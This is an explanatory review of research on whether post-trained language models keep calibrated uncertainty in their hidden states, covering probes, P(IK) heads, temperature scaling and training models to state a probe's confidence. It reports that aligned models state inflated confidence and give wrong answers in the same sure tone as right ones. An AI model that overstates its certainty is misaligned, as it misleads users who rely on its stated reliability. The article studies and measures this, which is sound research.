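# Whether Aligned Language Models Keep Calibrated Uncertainty in Their Internal Representations

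## What it would mean for a model to keep its uncertainty inside

A language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini start out as language models. Their developers then train them further to answer questions, follow instructions and behave acceptably, a process called alignment. The resulting assistants often sound more certain than they should. When a user asks for an obscure date, an assistant may give a wrong year in the same tone as a right one. If the user then asks how confident it is as a percentage, it may give "95%" in both cases.

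A very simple classifier, given a model's internal activations as it answers, can often estimate how likely the answer is to be right. Some information about reliability is evidently present in the model but missing from its reply. How much of this information survives alignment, and in what form, affects what developers should do. They can use it to build a warning signal if it is still there, but they need to train the model differently if alignment has destroyed it.

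### From text to a probability

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. In a small model such as Llama 3.1 8B that vector is a list of 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (32 of them in this model). At every position, each layer brings in information from earlier positions, an operation called attention, and then runs the result through a small neural network. It adds what it has computed to the vector that came in:

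h(next layer) = h(this layer) + update

A hidden state is the vector for one token after one layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so a 100-token prompt produces 3,200 hidden states, any of which may contain useful information.

After the last layer the model turns the hidden state at the final token into a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

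p(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Some of the information in a middle layer's hidden state may not show up in the next token's probability, because later layers can overwrite it or because it matters only for words further on.

### What each stage of training rewards

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, produces a base model. Developers adjust the model's weights so that it gives high probability to the token that comes next in a huge body of text. The penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Suppose a certain kind of sentence continues with "yes" 70% of the time and "no" otherwise. If the model gives "yes" probability q and "no" probability 1 − q, its average penalty is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is smallest when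 q = 0.7. Pretraining therefore pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the text.

The training after that, called post-training, usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect examples of good replies, written by people or by other models, and continue next-token training on them with the same penalty. Most of these replies answer the question directly, whether or not the model being trained has learned the relevant fact.

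Preference tuning comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to score the preferred reply above the rejected one. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual penalty as −log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)), where R is the reward model's score and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. An optimisation algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then shifts the language model towards replies that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

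Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) bases rewards on a program's checks instead of human preferences. The model attempts mathematics or programming problems, and the program tests the results and rewards correct answers.

None of these objectives specifically rewards probabilities that match frequencies. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) observe in *Just Ask for Calibration* that reinforcement learning encourages a model to put its probability on the preferred answer. Suppose that answer A is right for 70% of a set of questions and answer B for the other 30%, and that nothing in the wording distinguishes the two cases. A model that samples A and B in those proportions is right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A model that always gives A is right 70% of the time, so the reward favours it, and its probability for A rises towards 1 while its accuracy stays at 0.7. After such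 training, a token probability reflects which answer the model tends to choose more than how likely that answer is to be right. This sharpening alone is not evidence that the model has stopped representing the 70/30 split.

### Three places to look

Researchers estimate a model's uncertainty from the probability it gives to the tokens of its answer (token probability), from what it writes when asked how sure it is (stated confidence), or from its hidden states. In a common variant called P(True), they show the model an answer, ask whether it is correct, and take the probability of the token "true".

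Hidden states need an instrument, and the usual one is a linear probe. Researchers run the model on some thousands of questions with known answers. For each question they save the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, and mark the model's answer right (1) or wrong (0). They then look for a vector w and a number b such that

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)),

comes as close as possible to those marks. The model's own weights stay fixed throughout. The product w·h measures how far the hidden state h lies along the direction w, and b sets the point at which the probe reports 50%. A sum of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, a sum of −2 gives 0.12. For Llama 3.1 8B the entire probe is 4,097 numbers, which leaves it little room to work out the answers to the questions itself. Researchers then test it on questions that they kept out of the fitting.

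*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a typical result. It placed a linear probe just before the answer in models from two families, and on four sets of factual questions the probe was far better calibrated than the confidence the models stated. But the probe missed errors where a model gave the same wrong answer every time. On a set of mathematics problems, it still ranked answers usefully, but its percentages no longer matched how often the answers were right. The comparison also somewhat favors the probe, because it was trained using correct answers, unlike the model's stated confidence. This is one reason a probe's good calibration can mislead.

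### Calibration and discrimination

A source of confidence is calibrated if its numbers match frequencies: of all the answers that get 70%, about 70% are right. The standard summary of how far it falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each, and average the gaps with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

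ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 0.9 confidence, of which 42 are right, and 40 answers at 0.6, of which 20 are right. Accuracy in the upper bin is 42/60 = 0.7, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2. In the lower bin, accuracy is 20/40 = 0.5, so the gap is 0.1. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.16. Papers report ECE either as a decimal, as here, or as a percentage (16%).

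The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. In the example it is 0.254. A model that reported 0.62, the overall accuracy, for all 100 answers would have scored 0.236, so varying the confidence made the score worse.

The confidences still carried some information. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect sorting. The 62 right and 38 wrong answers form 2,356 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 840 of them and 1,156 are ties, which gives an AUROC of 0.60. This ability to sort is called discrimination, and a system can be perfectly calibrated without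 it. Tian and colleagues note that a system that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and always reports 50% has a perfect ECE.

Take 100 answers, 50 of them right, and two ways of scoring them:

| Confidence given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to every answer | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 to every right answer, 0.85 to every wrong one | 0.45 | 0.36 | 1.0 |

The constant score does better on ECE and Brier score, but it is useless for deciding which answers to check, and no relabelling can fix that because every answer gets the same score. The inflated score does badly on both measures but separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, so anyone with a few marked examples could correct it by reading 0.95 as "right" and 0.85 as "wrong". A rise in ECE after post-training therefore does not by itself show that a model has lost its uncertainty.

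### What post-training does to the outputs

Post-training usually makes both token probability and stated confidence less well calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU, a test of four-option questions from 57 disciplines. The ECE of the token probabilities rose by 15.8 percentage points on average, of which 13.1 came with post-training itself and the rest with the chat template, the markup that separates the user's messages from the assistant's. The confidence percentages that the models stated also became less well calibrated in all six. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama-70B's token probabilities, although ChatGPT and GPT-4 could often state a confidence that was better calibrated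 than their answer probabilities. In 2024, Leng and colleagues showed that models' stated confidence scores cluster at the top of the scale after PPO or DPO, while those of their SFT predecessors were more spread out.

| Model | Accuracy (%), base → post-trained | ECE of token probability | ECE of stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 → 69.1 | 0.07 → 0.17 | 0.35 → 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 → 79.3 | 0.06 → 0.11 | 0.17 → 0.41 |
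| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 → 73.0 | 0.04 → 0.24 | 0.45 → 0.65 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 → 83.2 | 0.04 → 0.14 | 0.40 → 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 → 58.1 | 0.06 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 → 74.5 | 0.10 → 0.25 | 0.52 → 0.68 |

These results are from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who ran the post-trained models in their chat template. The last column looks worse than a user's experience would suggest because the experimenters asked for a confidence in each of the four options in turn, and three of the four are always wrong. A model that assigned 90% confidence to every option would get an ECE of 0.65 on this test.

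Results for stated confidence are more mixed when calibration is measured only on the answer the model chose. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) tested three pairs of base and post-trained models this way on three benchmarks. Token probabilities became less calibrated in all nine comparisons. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was almost unchanged after post-training (71.8% to 71.7%), but its ECE rose from 4.4% to 21.3%. Stated confidence also rose in all nine comparisons, but its ECE fell in six of them because the base models had often been underconfident. Llama-3.1-8B answered 82.2% of a set of school science questions correctly but stated an average confidence of 49.2%. The post-trained version was equally accurate and stated 90.4%, which is too high but much closer to its accuracy. It is therefore safer to generalise that post-training raises stated confidence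 than that it ruins its calibration.

Part of the rise seems to come from reward models that score confident replies higher. Leng and colleagues attached a high confidence score to one copy of a reply and a low score to another, and found that reward models rated the high-confidence copy higher even when the reply was bad. Training with such a reward model rewards a language model for expressing certainty, regardless of what its hidden states contain.

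Reported confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented the same answer as either the assistant's or the user's and asked the models how confident they were in it. Confidence was 15.8 to 26.8 percentage points higher when the answer was presented as the assistant's, depending on the method of asking. The evidence for the answer is the same in both prompts, so the reported number must reflect something besides that evidence. The experiment doesn't show whether the lower figure is closer to any internal estimate the model has.

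Results from 2026 on particular training stages mostly agree. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested base and post-trained models on 22,267 factual queries and found that Mistral-Nemo-12B's ECE rose from 0.017 before post-training to 0.264 after. The base models rarely made high-confidence errors (0.2% to 0.5% of queries), whereas the post-trained models often gave invented answers a probability of 0.95 or more. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that confidence and overconfidence on mathematics problems both rise during RLVR, though the models' ECE on such problems was already above 0.3 before training. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), the result depends on where in the reasoning one measures. After reinforcement learning, token probabilities hardly distinguish right from wrong solutions at the start of the reasoning but separate them quickly later on.

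*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) is a clear exception. It took a Qwen3 model already trained with reinforcement learning and restored its calibration with SFT on the benchmark tasks and on judging its own answers. More reinforcement learning on the same data improved the model's accuracy but did not fix its calibration. The recovery is evidence that reinforcement learning had not erased everything the model needed for calibration, although the model could have relearned what was lost from the labels in the new training.

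Some models also show overconfidence by rarely declining to answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), following an argument by Adam Kalai and colleagues, points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) measures how often models answer factual questions wrongly instead of abstaining, by dividing wrong answers by the sum of wrong answers and abstentions. In autumn 2026, this rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). It was 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*,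 2026).

### Lost, unused or distorted

An overconfident output is compatible with three different conditions inside the model. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar division for any information that post-training no longer rewards, and presents formal tests to tell the cases apart. The paper uses "rescaled" to mean that the information accounts for less of the variation in the hidden states but the model still uses it. Here, the distortion is in the confidence scale.

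The uncertainty may be lost, in which case the assistant's hidden states no longer indicate how reliable an answer is. A new probe trained on those states would do no better than chance at telling reliable answers from unreliable ones, and developers would have to restore the information through training or get it from outside the model.

The model may instead keep its uncertainty but not use it when stating its confidence. A probe on the assistant would then separate right answers from wrong ones about as well as a probe on the base model did, but the "95%" in the reply would come from something else, such as a way of talking that the reward model scored highly. If an experimenter altered the part of the hidden state that carries the uncertainty, the stated number would not change.

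Or the model may keep its uncertainty but report it on a distorted scale, like the scorer that gave 0.95 to every right answer and 0.85 to every wrong one. Its stated confidence would still fall as the uncertainty in its hidden state rose, but it would start too high and fall too little. A correction fitted to a few hundred answers marked right or wrong would remove much of this miscalibration.

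## Trained heads that predict whether a model knows the answer

If a model contains information about its own reliability, researchers should be able to train it to report that information. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tried this at Anthropic in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, using models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They used only base models, apart from one short experiment.

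Their first method, P(True), needs no extra training. They applied it to answers sampled from the same model. When the prompt contained no worked examples from the task, the largest model's P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones but was badly calibrated. Adding twenty worked examples improved the calibration. On short-answer tasks, the judgements also improved when the prompt included several other answers the model had sampled for the same question.

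### How P(IK) works

The second method estimates P(IK), the probability that "I know", from the question alone. To make the labels, the researchers sampled 30 answers per question at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If 20 of the 30 were right, they added 20 copies of the question marked "I know" to the training set and 10 copies marked "I don't know". As in pretraining, the average penalty is smallest when the prediction matches the frequency, here 2/3, so the head learns to predict what share of the model's own samples will be right. A high share doesn't always mean that the model knows the answer. For example, a model that answered "name a composite number between 1 and 100" by picking integers at random would be right about three times in four.

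The prediction comes from a value head, an extra output alongside the next-token output that produces a single number. The head gives a value at every token, but the researchers applied the penalty only at the last token of the question, before any answer. They fine-tuned the entire model along with the head. They also tried training the model to state its confidence in words, from 0% to 100%, but dropped this when they saw no major gain on unfamiliar tasks in early experiments.

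On held-out questions from TriviaQA, the trivia collection used for training, the 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) was very well calibrated. The researchers then applied the same head to other tasks, and compared it with a head trained on four tasks at once:

| Task | Trained on trivia only (AUROC / Brier) | Trained on four tasks (AUROC / Brier) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
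| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| LAMBADA (missing word in a passage) | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

Discrimination carried over to new tasks better than calibration did. The trivia-only head ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its probabilities were far off, as the drop in Brier score after training on arithmetic shows. On LAMBADA, it gave low probabilities to almost everything. On GSM8K, which was in neither training set, the trivia-only head was mostly underconfident and the four-task head was overconfident.

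The head also responded to information in the prompt, although its training examples had contained no such information. P(IK) was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was founded in 2013, and it rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. Hints towards the solution of a mathematics problem raised P(IK) too, and correct hints raised it more than incorrect ones. The head must therefore have learned more than which topics are hard.

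### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

To test whether P(IK) measures only how hard a question is for any model, Kadavath and colleagues trained heads on two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture but different pretraining data. On the 650 trivia questions that only A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On the 826 that only B answered correctly, B's average was 0.477 and A's was 0.408. Each head picked up something specific to its own model, but the difference was only about six percentage points.

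They also trained each model to predict the other's success. Model B predicted its own success somewhat better than A did (AUROC 0.872 versus 0.846), but the two models predicted A's success equally well (both 0.863).

Training the P(IK) head also changes the model's weights, so the finished model may represent things it did not represent before. This is a serious problem for using P(IK) to find out what a model has retained. Suppose post-training had erased a model's uncertainty entirely. A head trained together with the weights could still learn from thousands of graded questions that, for example, the model usually gets the birth years of minor athletes wrong, and it could end up well calibrated on similar questions. This would show that the model can learn to predict its errors, but not that it had this information before the head was trained.

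### Recalibration with a single temperature

The one experiment in the 2022 paper on a post-trained model avoids this problem because it trains no head. Kadavath and colleagues took a model that had gone through RLHF and found its token probabilities badly miscalibrated. They then divided all its scores by a constant T before converting them to probabilities:

p(option i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

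With T = 2.5, the same value throughout, calibration was largely repaired on three different evaluations.

If a model's scores for the two options on one question differ by 5, it gives the favoured option a probability of 0.99. If its scores on another two-option question differ by 1, the probability is 0.73. Dividing all the scores by 2.5 lowers these probabilities to 0.88 and 0.60, but the first is still higher.

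The result suggests that RLHF made the scale of the model's scores too wide but preserved the differences between reliable and doubtful answers, because a single temperature constant cannot add information about particular questions. If RLHF had erased those differences, a suitable temperature could still have lowered average confidence to match average accuracy, but it could not have produced a range of probabilities that each matched the frequency of right answers.

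It is less clear how far this result generalises. It comes from a quick experiment on RLHF models from 2022, and the researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix. The result also applies only to token probabilities, not to stated confidence.

### Frozen and adapted models

In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) compared heads trained on a frozen model with heads trained while the model's weights were also updated. They used base and post-trained versions of LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B, and about 20,000 graded answers from 16 benchmarks. Unlike P(IK), their estimators took the proposed answer as input along with the question.

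The first estimator was a small neural network that took the frozen model's last layer as input. The second added low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix unchanged and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which has 16.8 million numbers, the two thin matrices in this study had 65,536 in total. The third combined LoRA with prompting the model with a question about whether the answer was correct.

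On multiple-choice MMLU questions, the frozen probe outperformed the usual ways of prompting a model for its confidence. When the models had to write their own answers, good performance required LoRA. LoRA with the prompt also generalized from multiple-choice questions to written answers, but the frozen probe did not. Training on about 1,000 graded answers worked almost as well as training on 20,000.

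One reading is that the frozen models contained the information in a form that a small network could not easily extract. Another is that LoRA taught them something new. Three further experiments by Kapoor and colleagues make the second reading hard to dismiss:

- They replaced the answers in the training data with incorrect options but kept the original labels, so that only the question could help predict the label. The resulting estimator did about as well as the frozen probe, though much worse than one trained on the real answers.
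- They replaced the model's hidden states with sentence embeddings, vectors that a separate program computes from the text. A classifier on these embeddings was competitive with the frozen probe.
- They trained Mistral 7B to judge LLaMA-2 7B's answers, and it did so better than LLaMA-2 7B itself.

Much of the frozen probe's performance could therefore have come from the question's wording and topic. The comparison may be a little unfair to frozen probes, however, because this probe read only the last layer, and later work found more usable information around the middle of the network. The main scores also average over base and post-trained versions, so they do not show what post-training changed.

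On programming problems, which the training data did not include, LoRA with the prompt raised LLaMA-2 7B's AUROC from 0.57 to 0.80. But the model solved only two of the 62 problems (3.2%), so that figure depends on the scores of just two correct solutions. Calibration improved greatly for the base Mistral 7B (ECE fell from 70% to 21%) but became slightly worse for LLaMA-2 7B and the post-trained Mistral.

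### P(IK) probes on frozen models

Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SCIURus*, removed the main objection to P(IK) by leaving the model's weights alone. They sampled 32 answers to each question and fitted a logistic probe to the last layer at the question's final token, using between 2,048 and 8,192 questions per task. Their eight models included three pairs of base and post-trained versions, each with its own refit probe:

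| Model (base → post-trained) | TriviaQA: balanced accuracy of probe | TriviaQA: ECE of probe | MMLU: balanced accuracy of probe | MMLU: ECE of probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.779 → 0.782 | 0.034 → 0.032 | 0.657 → 0.670 | 0.027 → 0.027 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.694 → 0.702 | 0.032 → 0.041 | 0.725 → 0.691 | 0.028 → 0.021 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.703 → 0.704 | 0.037 → 0.040 | 0.746 → 0.720 | 0.017 → 0.030 |

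Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the questions a model gets right and those it gets wrong, so 0.5 is chance. Across five question sets and three model pairs, balanced accuracy was higher for the post-trained version in nine comparisons and lower in six. ECE never exceeded 0.053 for the post-trained versions. These results show no sign that post-training removed the information such a probe needs. However, the probe may need only question difficulty, so the results are weaker evidence for self-knowledge than they appear.

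Teplica and colleagues built these probes for another purpose. They wanted to know whether a model's answer and its uncertainty come from the same parts of the network, and tested this with causal tracing. They ran each question normally, then ran it again with the embeddings of its subject (for example "Google Street View") set to zero. Finally they repeated the damaged run many times, each time restoring the hidden state at one place from the normal run. At each place they measured how far two quantities recovered: m, the model's probability for the first token of the correct answer, and p, the probe's output. If the same components serve both, the recoveries should match:

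(m_restored − m_damaged) / (m_normal − m_damaged) ≈ (p_restored − p_damaged) / (p_normal − p_damaged)

This rule explained more than 60% of the variation in m in most cases, and it beat a random shuffling of the locations in 403 of 414 tests across the eight models. The tests used a sample of 100 factual questions, excluding those where the correct answer had almost no probability to begin with. Switching off whole components gave a similar but looser match.

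The probe's estimate seems to depend on the same computation that retrieves the answer, in both base and post-trained models. This fits the idea that a confidence signal is a by-product of recall. It also suggests how the probe can fail. In some cases where a model was confidently wrong, the probe's output may have depended on the computation that retrieved the wrong answer. The experiment measured the probe's output, not the model's stated confidence, so it cannot show whether the model uses the signal when a user asks how sure it is.

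### Predicting success from the question alone

An even simpler probe appears in the work of Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*. They averaged the hidden states at the end of questions that a model went on to answer correctly, did the same for the questions it got wrong, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction:

w = μ_right − μ_wrong

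A new question's score is its position along the direction w. Fitting w on 2,560 TriviaQA questions worked as well as fitting it on 48,540. Five of the six models were post-trained, including Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, and the sixth was the base Llama 3.1 8B.

On held-out trivia, the direction's AUROC was 0.73 to 0.83, against 0.50 to 0.64 for the percentages the models stated. But a classifier given only an embedding of the question's text did better than the direction in five of the six models. On a new subject, which country a city is in, the direction did better, scoring 0.73 to 0.88 against the text classifier's 0.66 to 0.71. This is stronger evidence than the trivia result that hidden states contain information about the model's own knowledge beyond the wording of the question.

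The direction did worse than Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence on simple arithmetic (0.84 against 0.91) and was close to chance on GSM8K in every model (0.50 to 0.60). Some models replied "I don't know" without being told to, and the questions that got this reply had the lowest scores. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did not convert the scores into probabilities, so they measured only discrimination.

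The failure on GSM8K may be partly because a model has little information about a mathematics problem before working on it. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to give a confidence estimate before and after their reasoning. On one set of mathematics problems, its 30-billion-parameter model's average confidence before reasoning was 0.936 for problems it then solved and 0.912 for those it failed. After reasoning, the averages were 0.868 and 0.646. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the gap between solved and failed problems grew from 0.16 to 0.29.

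### Recent heads on post-trained models

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) is the closest recent successor to P(IK). It studied only post-trained models, namely Llama 3 8B Instruct and several sizes of Qwen2.5 Instruct. Ni, Bi and colleagues attached a linear head at the last token of the question and trained it together with LoRA in two stages. In the first stage, the target was self-consistency, the share of 20 sampled answers that agreed with the model's main answer. Computing this target doesn't require known correct answers, so they could train on more than 560,000 questions. In the second stage, they trained the head on as few as 1,000 questions with graded answers.

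| Method, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Average AUROC on five question sets |
|---|---|
| Confidence stated in words | 0.672 |
| Self-consistency over 20 samples | 0.736 |
| Head trained on self-consistency only | 0.712 |
| Head trained on 1,000 graded questions only | 0.734 |
| Head trained on self-consistency, then 1,000 graded questions | 0.844 |
| Head trained on 560,000 graded questions | 0.862 |

The first stage trains the head to predict how consistently the model will answer, which is a fact about the model rather than the world. The head can learn this from the question, which supports the view that post-trained models retain some information about their own answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) uses a related test on base models, training a small LoRA to predict the kind of answer the model will give. Its theory links success on this test to calibrated answers only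 for models trained by next-token prediction, and the paper warns that reinforcement learning can break the link.

On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining several facts, self-consistency barely separated right answers from wrong ones (0.554), and the head did no better after the first stage (0.544). Training on a thousand graded questions from across the training sets raised the head's score to 0.821. The model was often consistently wrong on this set, and the head evidently learned from the grades which questions those were. Ni and colleagues also trained the head with the model frozen, and it performed worse than with LoRA.

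High scores on such tests do not guarantee a useful warning signal. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, trained a LoRA estimator in the style of Kapoor and colleagues on Qwen3.5-9B, giving it the question, the model's reasoning and the final answer. They used its confidence to decide whether to accept the model's judgement or a human's on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. No method they tested, including this one, consistently did better than always relying on the model or always relying on the human, whichever was more accurate overall.

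## Probes on post-trained models compared with what the models say

Researchers have also had a frozen post-trained model answer a question and state its confidence, then compared that number with a probe's estimate for the same answer. In studies from 2025 and 2026, the probe was nearly always better calibrated, but it was not always better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

The models in these studies had different kinds of post-training, which papers often don't distinguish. The most detailed evidence comes from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, usually as a result of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

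### A probe between the reasoning and the answer

Xi, Zhang and colleagues tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. They treat both as trained with reinforcement learning on correct answers and do not separate out any preference tuning. The prompt asked each model to think step by step, then give an answer and a confidence score from 1 to 100. The probe read the hidden state at the last token before the answer, after the reasoning was complete. For Qwen, this was a vector of 5,120 numbers after layer 24 of 40.

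The researchers fitted a logistic probe on answers to about 10,000 TriviaQA questions, which a separate language model had graded. They then sampled ten answers to each of 1,000 new questions from TriviaQA and from three sets that the probe had never seen. These are the results for Qwen:

| Question set | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
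| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.825 | 0.948 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.812 | 0.913 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.705 | 0.826 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 | 0.627 | 0.704 |

Ministral showed the same pattern. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.247 on TriviaQA and 0.627 on EntityQuestions, compared with 0.023 and 0.043 for the probe. Some replies contained no readable confidence score, but the gap remained when Xi and colleagues compared only the questions for which every method produced enough scores.

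Qwen's stated confidence roughly indicated which TriviaQA questions were doubtful. When the researchers sorted the questions into ten groups by average stated confidence, the lowest group averaged 67.5% and the highest 98.9%. Accuracy in those groups was 14.1% and 98.9%, and the probe's averages were 19.1% and 98.6%. Nearly all of the model's stated scores fell in the top third of the scale, so the scale looks distorted. The probe's higher AUROC shows that the stated scores also left out some usable information, which rescaling could not restore.

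Part of the probe's advantage comes from its access to graded answers. When Xi and colleagues recalibrated the stated scores on TriviaQA answers, the scores' ECE on TriviaQA fell to 0.013, as good as the probe's, but it still averaged 0.274 on the other three sets. They also fitted a classifier to visible features of the reply, including the length of the reasoning, the number of hesitations, the token probabilities and the stated score. Its AUROC averaged 0.697 on the three unfamiliar sets, compared with 0.795 for the probe in the same tests. The hidden state evidently contains information about reliability that is not in these features.

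The ECE of 0.014 on EntityQuestions probably owes a little to luck. Forty combinations of layer and settings did almost equally well on the TriviaQA questions used to choose between them, and the worst of the forty had an ECE of 0.079 on EntityQuestions. That is still far below the 0.529 for stated confidence.

The SimpleQA result is weaker than its ECE suggests. Qwen answered only 6.6% of these questions correctly, so giving every answer a 6.6% chance of being right would have produced a Brier score of 0.062, better than the probe's 0.076. That constant forecast requires knowing the accuracy in advance, while the probe had learned its scale on a set where 73% of answers were right. Even so, the probe ranks answers only modestly well on questions this hard, and most of its improvement over the stated score comes from being less severely overconfident.

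### Knowing the question and knowing the answer

A probe can be well calibrated even if it can't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each, and gets nine answers right on question A and one right on question B. A probe that gives 0.9 to every answer to A and 0.1 to every answer to B is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.90, even though it gives right and wrong answers to each question the same score.

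Xi and colleagues took questions that a model had answered both correctly and incorrectly, and compared scores only among answers to the same question. The probe's within-question AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral. Counting how often the model gave each answer did about as well (0.637 and 0.669), and the model's stated confidence did worse (0.596 and 0.544). Even on TriviaQA, where Qwen's probe had an overall AUROC of 0.948, its within-question AUROC was 0.743.

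The probe was therefore poor at choosing between answers. With 32 samples per TriviaQA question, picking the answer with the highest probe score gave Qwen an accuracy of 77.8%, compared with 77.1% for picking the most common answer. At least one of the 32 answers was right for 87.9% of the questions. So the probe mostly detects whether the model can answer a question, and only weakly detects whether a particular answer is correct.

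An experiment with multiple-choice questions shows which kind of ignorance the probe can detect. The researchers refitted the probe on MMLU and asked Qwen each test question four times, with the options in a different order each time:

| Qwen's behaviour across the four orders | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Average probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer each time, correct | 98.7% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
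| Answer changes with the order | 42.0% | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Same answer each time, wrong | 4.4% | 0.89 | 0.67 |

When Qwen was guessing, the probe's score dropped much further than Qwen's stated confidence did. When Qwen had a firm false belief, the probe put the chance that the belief was right at about two-thirds.

### Training a model to state the probe's score

If the probe reads information that is in the model but missing from its reply, a little training might be enough to get that information into the reply. Xi and colleagues tested this by self-distillation, which means training a model on edited versions of its own replies. They sampled 20 replies to each of 15,000 TriviaQA questions and scored them with the probe. Then they replaced the confidence stated in each reply with the probe's score and left the answer unchanged. In one example, Qwen wrongly named York as the first British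 city to be a European City of Culture, with 85% confidence, and the edited reply kept York but lowered the confidence to 66%.

A second language model filtered out replies in which the wording clashed with the new number. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of each model on 10,000 of the remaining replies. For comparison, they trained other students on the same kind of data with different confidence scores. One set of scores used empirical accuracy, the share of the 20 answers that were right. Another used the share of the 20 that agreed with the answer in question. The results for Qwen were:

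| Confidence the student learned to state | ECE on TriviaQA | ECE on the other three sets | AUROC on the other three sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original post-trained model) | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| The original stated scores | 0.159 | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.063 | 0.236 | 0.753 |
| Empirical accuracy | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| The probe's score for the reply | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
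| The probe's average score for the question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |

The fourth row is surprising because the student that learned from the probe's average was better calibrated than the one that learned from empirical accuracy, even though empirical accuracy is the better estimate of how often the model will be right. In the multiple-choice version of the experiment, the typical error against accuracy on fresh samples was 0.066 for empirical accuracy and 0.255 for the probe's average.

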